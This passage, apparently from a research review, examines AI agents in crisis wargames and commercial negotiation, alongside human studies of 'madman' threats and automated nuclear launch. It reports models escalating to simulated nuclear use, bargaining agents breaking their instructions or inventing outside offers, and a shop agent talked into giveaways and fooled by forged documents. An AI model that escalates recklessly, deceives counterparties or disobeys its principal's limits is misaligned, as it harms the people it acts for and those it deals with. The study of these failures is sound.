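GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against rivals but lost all four that had no deadline. If deadlines made no difference and the six wins were spread at random among the twelve games, the chance of this would be 3 per cent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the games with and without deadlines also differed in other ways.

GPT-5.2 faced weaker opposition overall in the deadline games. Three of its four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest model overall, while five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini, the weakest. But GPT-5.2 also lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three deadline games against it, so weaker opposition can't fully explain the improvement.

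The scenarios also differed, as Payne acknowledges. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. The open-ended scenarios had no such advice, so GPT-5.2 may have been following it when it escalated under a deadline. The contest over minerals is better evidence for the effect of a deadline, because it had a time limit without the advice, and GPT-5.2 escalated to nuclear use and won both times. Running one scenario with and without a time limit would be an easy way to settle the question.

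Accidents may also have improved GPT-5.2's record with deadlines. It might still have won those two games without them, with its chosen moves of 950 and 725, but if it had lost both, that record would be four wins and four losses.

Payne also did not measure exploitability directly. A researcher could do so by taking a position from one of the games and showing Claude two versions of the record, one in which GPT-5.2 had always backed down and one in which it had carried out its threats. If Claude escalated more after reading the first version, and did better as a result, that would be strong evidence of exploitation.

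Newer versions have replaced all three models, as Payne expected. He also found, more broadly, that a model can look safely restrained in one kind of crisis and behave very differently in another, and this finding is more likely to last.

### The 95 per cent figure

News coverage of the tournament highlighted a figure of 95 per cent but differed on what it measured. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling and threats. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reports that at least one tactical nuclear weapon went off in 95 per cent of the games.

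Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side did so in every game. At least one side reached rung 450 or higher in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21), which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. But that category includes rungs 850 and 950, which are threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made a threat at that level when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those happened in three separate games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in those games, the number of games with nuclear use drops to 17, or 81 per cent.

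Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) goes further, stating that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations. That is wrong about GPT-5.2, which reached 450 in 9 of its 14 appearances (counting its game against itself as two), and in only one of the six appearances without a deadline.

### Where the escalation comes from

In an earlier study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play out 14-day crises among eight invented nations. Their policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (2024) borrows the strategist Herman Kahn's description of escalation as a competition in risk-taking and resolve. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only model without training on human feedback,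 escalated most severely, which fits Payne's suggestion that such training encourages restraint. But a single model played all eight nations in each simulation, so the study could not show whether one model can take advantage of another.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted this design to test whether users could make a model less aggressive. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten simulations for each change they tested. Action scores ranged from −2 for a peace offer to 60 for nuclear escalation.

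| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Private planning to balance goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private planning about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Some of the fall in the average score at lower temperatures may come from the scoring, because a random nuclear strike raises the average far more than a random peace offer lowers it. The de-escalation prompt, which added fewer than 50 words to the instructions, eliminated nuclear actions, although the ten baseline simulations had included only about six.

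Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. Every nation in a simulation also received the same treatment, so no calmed nation faced an opponent that was still aggressive. These limitations matter because a restrained model can still lose. GPT-5.2 would have scored well on a test of restraint, but it lost all four of its open-ended games in Payne's study. To find out whether the prompt makes a delegate exploitable, Elbaum and Panter would need to give it to only one nation in a simulation.

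Commentators disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the texts that models learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to back down or live with a defeat. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are no evidence of how people would behave in a crisis. That objection matters little here, because the delegated negotiator is itself a model.

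League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the games cause the escalation instead. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words rather than choosing from a menu. At first they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again found ways to avoid war. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

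They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot separate the possible causes, but their third version shows that models can escalate without a menu of aggressive options. It is also the most like delegation, because a principal always gives its delegate an objective. An aircraft maker that tells its agent to get the part at the old price puts that agent in Red's position.

Payne's results suggest that both the model and the game matter. In the scenario about keeping allies loyal, Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125. The scenario was the same, so the models must account for much of the difference. Yet GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently under a deadline. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the format of the moves. This would show how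 much the game contributes, but the runs would have to be repeated with other models to separate that effect from the models' dispositions.

### What models recommend in a single answer

A much larger study removes the game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. The benchmark is a joint project of the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Half of the scenarios concern escalation. One asks what a country should do after conventional strikes have destroyed half of its nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend no escalation, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. These are the results for five of the models:

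| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 55% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 32% | 22% | 1.0% |

In both the benchmark and the tournament, models threaten nuclear attack far more readily than they choose all-out war. The reported threat rates also conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counts the games that include a threat, while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. A model that made a nuclear threat on 15 per cent of turns would make at least one in 83 per cent of games lasting eleven turns, the average length when there was a deadline.

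The benchmark and the games are harder to reconcile on nuclear use. GPT-5.2 recommended it in fewer than one benchmark answer in 10,000, yet it reached a rung that involves using nuclear weapons in at least four of its eight deadline games. Alarming wording alone had a small effect in the benchmark. Adding sentences that described a threat to survival and mentioned advisers who favoured a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of GPT-5.2's answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use from 12.8 to 17.0 per cent. The combination of a losing position, a last turn and rules that rewarded escalation seems to matter much more than alarming language.

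The models also rank differently in the two tests. Claude made strategic nuclear threats in more of Payne's games than the other two models did, and GPT-5.2 looked timid until it faced a deadline. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear threats more often than Claude does. Jensen and colleagues used a later version of Claude, which may explain part of this difference. A company that used one of these tests to choose a tough or gentle negotiator could not rely on it to behave the same way in the other. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) likewise warns against treating the results as a ranking of models' suitability for nuclear decision support.

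The benchmark also bears on League and Dawson's question about menus. In a small check across all four areas of nuclear policy, the researchers added "None of the above" and let the models propose something else. The models did so in 40 of 136 answers, often combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. At least one of two expert coders matched 28 of the 40 proposals to the model's usual choice from the menu. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the usual choice and four were more forceful. The menu therefore hides some conditional bargaining but probably doesn't create most of the escalation.

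The country being advised made a bigger difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. Either way, an opponent rehearsing against the delegate has to have it advise the right country.

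An opponent could not reliably predict a model's choice from one rehearsal. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models in Cobben and colleagues' simple games were much more consistent. But an opponent can rehearse many times and learn the odds of each choice, which are all it needs in a single round of chicken.

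## Negotiation experiments: threats, hard bargaining and walking away

The aircraft maker's agent haggles with suppliers, so experiments with prices and contracts resemble its job more than simulated crises do. An agent can negotiate badly by conceding too easily, by misjudging whether the other side means what it says, or by holding out until the talks fail. Making an agent tougher may fix the first problem but worsen the third, so it helps to consider them separately.

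### Threats, real and pointless

For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues wrote 101 short scenarios in which somebody threatens a language model's user. In one, a dubious company threatens to pay to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in the company's directory. The model can only give in or refuse. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener instead says it will spend money on something that doesn't matter to the user, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

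To test surrogate goals, which redirect threats at something harmless, the researchers needed models that give in to some threats and refuse others. Many did not. In early runs, some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompt to get more varied responses and told the models to refuse pointless threats. The published rates describe models under those instructions, and the models date from about 2023–24, so the early runs only hint at how a current model behaves by default.

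Either habit could lead to bad results in the aircraft case. Never giving in works only if few suppliers are bound regardless of what the delegate does. A delegate that gave in to anything phrased as a threat would be easy to exploit, because a supplier could win the full 10 without laying anybody off or running any risk.

Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the second habit comes from models' training text. People seldom make pointless threats, so if a character in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the target probably has some reason to mind. A model that reasons this way may be right that the threatener is serious, but it fails to check how much the threatened act would harm its user. Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond take up a related question in a forthcoming paper, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*.

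### Giving ground when nobody has made a threat

Most bargaining experiments contain no threat beyond a refusal to trade. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, with the same model playing both sides. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs typically settled halfway, at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Three of the four models, when selling, often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

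The researchers then varied each side's bargaining power by changing its alternatives and time pressure. GPT-4o-mini's typical price stayed at $225,000 in all six versions that also gave the models details of the house and the local market. The models generally conceded more when they were in the stronger position. A supplier would find it hard to pressure such a model by pointing out that the aircraft maker's stock is low, but only because the model responds so little to which side needs the deal more.

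*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three. They valued the chips differently, and each knew only their own values. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o groups captured 62 per cent of the possible gains and human groups 59 per cent. The Bayesian programs captured between 74 and 80 per cent, depending on the version.

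GPT-4o and the human players reached similar totals but traded very differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five for one, and were more likely to propose trades that would leave them worse off. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered and had many proposals refused.

Qian and colleagues put only one kind of player in each group, so whatever a generous model gave away went to another copy of itself and still counted towards the group's total. In a group of Bayesian programs, a generous model would presumably lose those gains to them. But the Bayesian program accepts any trade that leaves it even slightly better off, so an opponent that could commit to a stingy offer would get nearly all the gains from the trade.

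Stronger models seem to avoid the worst concessions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. They had ten rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed.

Agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time. They had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money, but one side accepted such a contract in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models. The figure was 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the top tier.

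How the buyer and seller split the gains depended heavily on which company had made the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the other two companies' flagships.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) reports that more capable agents increase the joint gains and also take more from weaker agents, based on more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. That may well be the general trend, but the example of Qwen3-Max shows that an aircraft maker can't rely on a model's overall ability to protect it in a particular negotiation.

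The split depended most on how patient each side was. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, a number that sets how much value a deal loses with each round of delay, and told both agents both numbers. These numbers explained 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. A company can therefore gain by telling its agent to bargain as if the company were more patient than it is. But the agents in the experiment read the other side's patience as a fact in their instructions. A real supplier would only claim that it could wait, and the aircraft maker's agent would have to decide whether to believe it.

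### Knowing what the other side wants

Better information about an opponent ought to help. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this at Salesforce with simulated car sales covering ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba. The researchers gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities, and ran 100 trials of each version. On their scale, 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the best possible contract. The averages cover only trials that ended in a deal:

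| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's average | Seller's average | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller often named the buyer's priorities correctly in its written reasoning, but then tended to supply what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. Across all versions, when the two sides wanted different options for things like the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred vehicle type or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't.

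If a failed negotiation counts as 0, giving the list to the seller alone lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's at about 0.56. But the failure rates are noisy. When neither side had a list, 13 per cent of negotiations failed in the first experiment and only 5 per cent in a second.

The final price followed the first price anyone named, an effect known as anchoring, and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. That correlation alone doesn't prove the opening price caused the final one, since the agents chose their own opening prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which the researchers set the seller's opening price for a camera. Raising it from $520 to $550 increased the average final price by between $5 and $15, depending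 on which of three older Gemini models was buying. For two of the three, the price was lower when the buyer made the first offer.

An opponent can use anchoring without making a threat or running much risk, but the gains are modest. A supplier that added $30 to its opening price would keep at most $15 of it, whereas a supplier that committed itself against a delegate that always yields would keep everything.

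### Judging how tough the other side is

To judge credibility, an agent has to work out what kind of opponent it faces. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, measured this with simulated opponents. Each opponent had a limit price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), which the researchers knew but the agent did not. Thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each played 1,800 negotiations of up to ten rounds and reported their beliefs about the opponent during play.

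The strongest models' beliefs did not become more accurate as the talks went on, and for some models they became less accurate. Most of the error was about the opponent's stance. This is a problem for a delegate that has to learn from a supplier's behavior whether the supplier is truly reckless or only pretending to be.

The simulator chose each price before a language model wrote the accompanying message, so the message's tone never affected the price. Some opponents' messages revealed their real stance, while others revealed little. All thirteen models did worse against the more revealing opponents, by 0.9 to 6.3 per cent of the available gains, and the difference was statistically clear for nine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play erratic.

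Most of the models did worst against opponents that combined hard bargaining with pressuring messages, so the results don't show how much of the harm came from the messages. The researchers could test feigned toughness directly by giving a conciliatory opponent an aggressive tone and changing nothing else. Their simulator already keeps tone separate from price.

In one version, the researchers helped each agent by telling it the exact probability of every type of opponent, given the talks so far. In another, they told it the opponent's actual type. Knowing the probabilities closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best strategy the researchers could compute, but knowing the actual type closed the whole gap. So Opus 4.7 could use a fact about its opponent far better than it could use probabilities, which are mostly what a negotiator has in brinkmanship. In the one-round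 game of chicken, for example, the delegate should stand firm if there is a 4 per cent chance that the supplier will stand firm, but yield if the chance is 7 per cent.

Bluffs have affected language models since the early experiments. In 2024 Federico Bianchi and colleagues gave agents different personas in a test platform called NegotiationArena, and acting desperate improved an agent's results against GPT-4. Shah and colleagues put the gain from such behaviour at up to 20 per cent, and also found that models bluffed without a persona. In the house negotiations, o4-mini invented an outside offer in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for people. A buyer's agent may therefore face false claims even when nobody on the other side intends to deceive it.

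### Holding out until the talks fail

An agent can also lose by refusing too often. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, GPT-4o-mini closed only 52 per cent of the negotiations where a deal was possible. A crude program that gave up 30 per cent of its remaining room with every offer closed 99.9 per cent and earned about twice as much. The other twelve models closed at least 95 per cent.

When no price suited both sides, twelve of those thirteen models never made a deal, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one in fewer than one case in 500, so the models were not simply accepting any deal. A company can apparently give a strong model a limit price and expect it to walk away when the limit rules out a deal. However, three models broke a rule in 1 to 2 per cent of negotiations, for instance by making an offer beyond their own limit.

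Trying to make agents bargain harder can cause this failing. Cosentino and colleagues required each agent to name something it wanted in return before it conceded anything. When each side knew the other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals became no more efficient.

Coercion carries the same danger. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents that had to coerce another agent over a meeting time won their preferred slot in 53.5 per cent of runs, but 44.7 per cent of runs ended without a deal. A short time limit may have inflated the second figure. A supplier with those odds in the aircraft case would lose about 35 on average.

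Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran the largest experiment on bargaining style, as a competition. Liang and Xu report that it included 182,812 negotiations between agents whose prompts came from 286 people. Warm agents reached agreement more often, while dominant ones were especially good at securing a larger share of the value for themselves. A company choosing between the two styles would need to know how much it would lose if a negotiation failed.

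### Agents that trade with real people

In Project Vend, a 2025 trial by Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away. After one employee asked why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, the agent announced that it would stop offering discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

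Anthropic later moved the shop to newer models and added a second agent, as chief executive, to supervise the first. The new agent approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. They also used forged documents to convince it that the company's board had suspended the chief executive's powers.

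The discounts clearly show the agent conceding too easily. At worst, the customers threatened not to buy, and often they just asked again. They persisted like the supplier that always stands firm, except that they lost nothing by asking again. The forged documents exploited the agent's failure to judge credibility, and a supplier could similarly forge a board resolution forbidding it to lower its price. Anthropic's employees and the reporters were probably more determined to fool the agent than ordinary shoppers would be, but a supplier with a large contract at stake might be just as determined.

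In Project Deal, another Anthropic trial, Claude agents bought and sold employees' real belongings with no human involved in the bargaining. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Differences between agents can therefore cost people money even when nobody tries to trick an agent.

### When a failed deal costs more than nothing

A failed sale does little harm. The shopkeeper keeps a can of drink, and the simulated buyer and seller each score zero. Such a small loss affects how stubborn a sensible agent should be.

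Suppose 10 is at stake and the opponent's offer would leave the agent with 3. The agent can accept, or hold out for all 10 and risk failure. If failure would leave it with nothing, its critical risk is 70 per cent, so it should hold out unless the chance of failure is higher than that. If failure would mean a loss of 90, its critical risk is 7 per cent. Conceding quickly is therefore a worse mistake in these experiments than in the aircraft case, and holding out too long is a less serious one.

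Zhang and colleagues' results show how much this matters for choosing an agent. The last column below recalculates six models' scores as if every missed deal cost nine times the available gain, the same proportion as in the aircraft case:

| Model | Possible deals closed | Share of available gain | Share if failure cost nine times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
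| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 | −4.11 |

GLM-5.1 gets the best terms of the thirteen models when it makes a deal, but it misses about one possible deal in twenty. After rescoring, it drops from second place to twelfth, while Doubao, which gives away almost half the gain, rises from twelfth to sixth. A company that picked its toughest agent from the original scores could end up with one that regularly closed its production line by missing deals.

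The models might well behave differently if they knew that failure was ruinous. Most models in Cobben and colleagues' stories yielded when the worst outcome was a catastrophe for both sides, so GLM-5.1 might reach more deals if it knew what a closed line would cost. But the same caution could make it easier to push around, and price experiments can't measure that because their simulated opponents have few ways to threaten it. They could refuse an offer or walk away, but they couldn't bind themselves to a position or raise the cost of delay each round, as the supplier does when it lays off its crew.

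## Evidence from people: reckless leaders, automated threats and cautious machines

National leaders have many more ways to look dangerous than the simulated buyers and sellers in those price experiments did, and some have tried to seem unstable on purpose. Political scientists have used surveys and records of past disputes to check whether this helps.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, ran the first large statistical test of the Madman Theory. She used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed to others, then looked at militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. If seeming mad deters, other states should start fewer disputes with such leaders. If seeming mad helps leaders coerce, the states they start disputes with should retaliate less often.

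McManus (2020) later corrected a coding error in her measure of relative military strength and republished all the results. The corrected results show that seeming mad does not deter other states. Her coefficients imply that states were several times as likely to start a dispute with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness as with one who had none, and somewhat more likely if the reputation was slight.

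The evidence on coercion is shakier. Targets retaliated in 42 per cent of the 759 disputes. Where the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, the coefficients imply a rate of nearly 60 per cent. But such leaders started only about 14 of the disputes, and the effect disappears when reputation is averaged over five or ten years. McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017) had already suggested that seeming mad may be counterproductive for a leader.

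A reputation for slight madness may help leaders of weaker states. When a leader seemed only slightly mad and his state had less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military capabilities, targets were less likely to hit back. McManus thinks strong states gain less because their promises to stop are harder to believe. By the same reasoning, a small supplier with a slightly erratic owner might get its price rise, while the aircraft maker would have a reason to resist a dominant supplier with the same owner.

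These are correlations, and conflict can itself give a leader a reputation for madness. McManus uses the previous year's reputation to reduce this problem, but many feuds last longer than a year. The results also depend heavily on a few leaders. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence the deterrence result.

Survey experiments avoid these problems because a researcher can change how mad a leader sounds while holding everything else constant. Their results are more favorable to the theory. Schwartz (2023) ran five such experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but significantly harms the leader at home. McManus has since run surveys too, and according to CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of a talk on that work, perceived madness makes threats more credible and promises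 of peace less credible, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

The surveys and the historical record can both be right. A survey mostly captures the first reaction to a threat, when credibility helps the threatener. The record also includes what other states do in the following years, after deciding that a leader can't be trusted to keep a bargain.

Losing support at home can weaken a reckless leader's threats. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* argues that voters want competent leaders and turn against one who seems crazy, so foreign governments start to doubt that he can keep going. In 2025, after voters and businesses reacted badly, President Trump paused many of his tariffs for 90 days before he had struck a single deal. The United States later cut its tariffs on China from 145 to 30 per cent without getting any specific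 concession in return. A reckless supplier has to answer to its bank, its workers and its other customers. If the aircraft maker's agent can see that the bank is losing patience, it should lower its estimate of how long the supplier will hold out.

A delegate can also use its principal's reputation for recklessness. In 2017 Trump reportedly told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" instead of giving it a 30-day deadline. Lighthizer could then stay reasonable while the threat came from the president. The US never withdrew from the trade agreement, reportedly because Trump's chief economic adviser took the withdrawal letter from his desk. An opponent facing this tactic should therefore consider who around the principal could stop him from carrying out the threat.

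Acting mad can also make it harder for an opponent to understand what is being demanded. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, describe how President Nixon put some nuclear forces on alert in 1969, hoping to frighten the Soviets into pushing North Vietnam to negotiate. The Soviets noticed the alert but couldn't tell what Nixon wanted, and may have thought it was about their border conflict with China. The supplier in the aircraft case could fail the same way if its layoffs looked like ordinary cost-cutting.

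Seitz and Talmadge accept that Trump has won some concessions, for instance from Britain, but attribute them to America's economic strength. This makes it hard to judge from individual successes whether erratic behaviour works, since a powerful state that behaves erratically may get its way because it is powerful.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A leader who seems mad still makes the final decision, so the other side can hope that he will come to his senses. Handing the decision to a machine could remove that hope. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in *Delegating Destruction* with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom.

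Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other he announces that an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions, and in the second they confirm that the system is on.

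Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should help to cross it. They also judged the risk that Russia would launch by mistake even if NATO held back. These are the differences that automation made:

| Respondents | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing it | Perceived risk of a mistaken launch |
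|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public (2023) | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public (2024) | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament (2024) | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of those who read about the human one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing it. The first experiment also included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second experiment because a real system might have an override. In that experiment, the effect on willingness to yield was no longer statistically clear.

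Automation can make a threat more believable in two ways. First, it lets a side precommit, because a computer will carry out even a threat of ruinous war unless someone programs it to hold back. Second, the system may malfunction, which adds a risk that neither side controls, as in Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance."

But a risk of malfunction gives the target a reason to yield only if yielding would reduce that risk. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived danger by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it didn't. If respondents meant these figures literally, someone weighing the risks would have had no extra reason to hold back, yet respondents were more willing to do so. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once it had won, or the machine may have frightened them. A follow-up survey could test both explanations.

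The politicians' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether a person or a machine controlled the launch, but were still less willing to defy the threat when a machine controlled it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine and wanted to avoid the worst case. This explanation requires the politicians to dislike uncertainty itself, because someone who only weighs outcomes by their probability would treat an uncertain estimate of 39 per cent the same as a confident one.

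Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that a politician who backs down could justify it to voters more easily by pointing to an unprecedented machine. That would also matter for other delegates, since most answer to someone. A purchasing manager might find it easier to tell the board that the supplier's software was going to close the line automatically than to admit giving in to the supplier's owner.

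Each politician read both versions, in random order, while members of the public read only one. Some politicians may therefore have guessed the purpose of the comparison and adjusted their answers, though their estimates of nuclear use should probably then have changed too.

The experiments also give the threatener proof that its threat is automatic, which is hard to get in practice. People have to build an automated system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it, and the target can doubt each step. Even the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, which monitored for a nuclear attack and checked whether the leadership was still in contact, left the final decision to an officer in a bunker. If a supplier told the aircraft maker that its software would close the line at midnight unless a signed contract arrived, the aircraft maker would reasonably suspect that somebody at the supplier could turn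 the software off.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automated threat to cause a bigger backlash than a human one, but found no clear difference in how threatening Russia seemed or in support for military spending and nuclear disarmament. Hostility to Russia was already high in both groups, so it had little room to grow. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also found that automated threats made the public feel more threatened and more supportive of military spending than vague threats that didn't mention nuclear weapons. A supplier that automated its threat might likewise win this contract but push the aircraft maker to pay for a second source.

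All the respondents were people imagining a crisis that their answers could not affect. Neither the surveys nor the language model experiments with simple games tested how an AI delegate would respond to an automated threat.

### Do people push harder against machines?

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied how people treat a machine that they expect to be cooperative in *Algorithm exploitation*. In nine experiments, nearly 2,000 people each played a single game for small sums of money against either an anonymous person or an AI agent that imitated the choices people make in the same game.

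| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (cooperating means yielding) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, last move | 43% | 22% |

The biggest gap is in the trust game, where the first player takes a risk by trusting the second, who can share the gains equally or take everything. Three-quarters of participants shared when a person had trusted them, compared with about a third when the AI had.

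Participants expected the AI to be at least as cooperative as a person. In chicken, 70 per cent predicted that the AI would yield, and 67 per cent predicted that a person would. They also weren't simply trying to beat a machine. In the stag hunt, a player who abandons a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than by cooperating, and there was no statistically clear difference in how participants treated people and AI. In the reciprocity game, participants who took advantage of a kind partner felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI.

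The result for chicken is the most relevant to brinkmanship but among the least secure. It is based on 204 people and would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if Karpus and colleagues had not predicted the direction of the difference in advance. The trust-game result held up, but when they later had 214 more people play chicken against an AI described in different words, more of them yielded than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this increase partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious during the COVID-19 pandemic.

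The disaster in this version of chicken was also very mild. Both players got 70 points if both yielded and nothing if both stood firm. If only one yielded, that player got 20 and the other 100. Let *p* be the probability that the other player stands firm. The two moves are then worth, on average:

- yield: 70(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 70 − 50*p*
- stand firm: 100(1 − *p*) + 0·*p* = 100 − 100*p*

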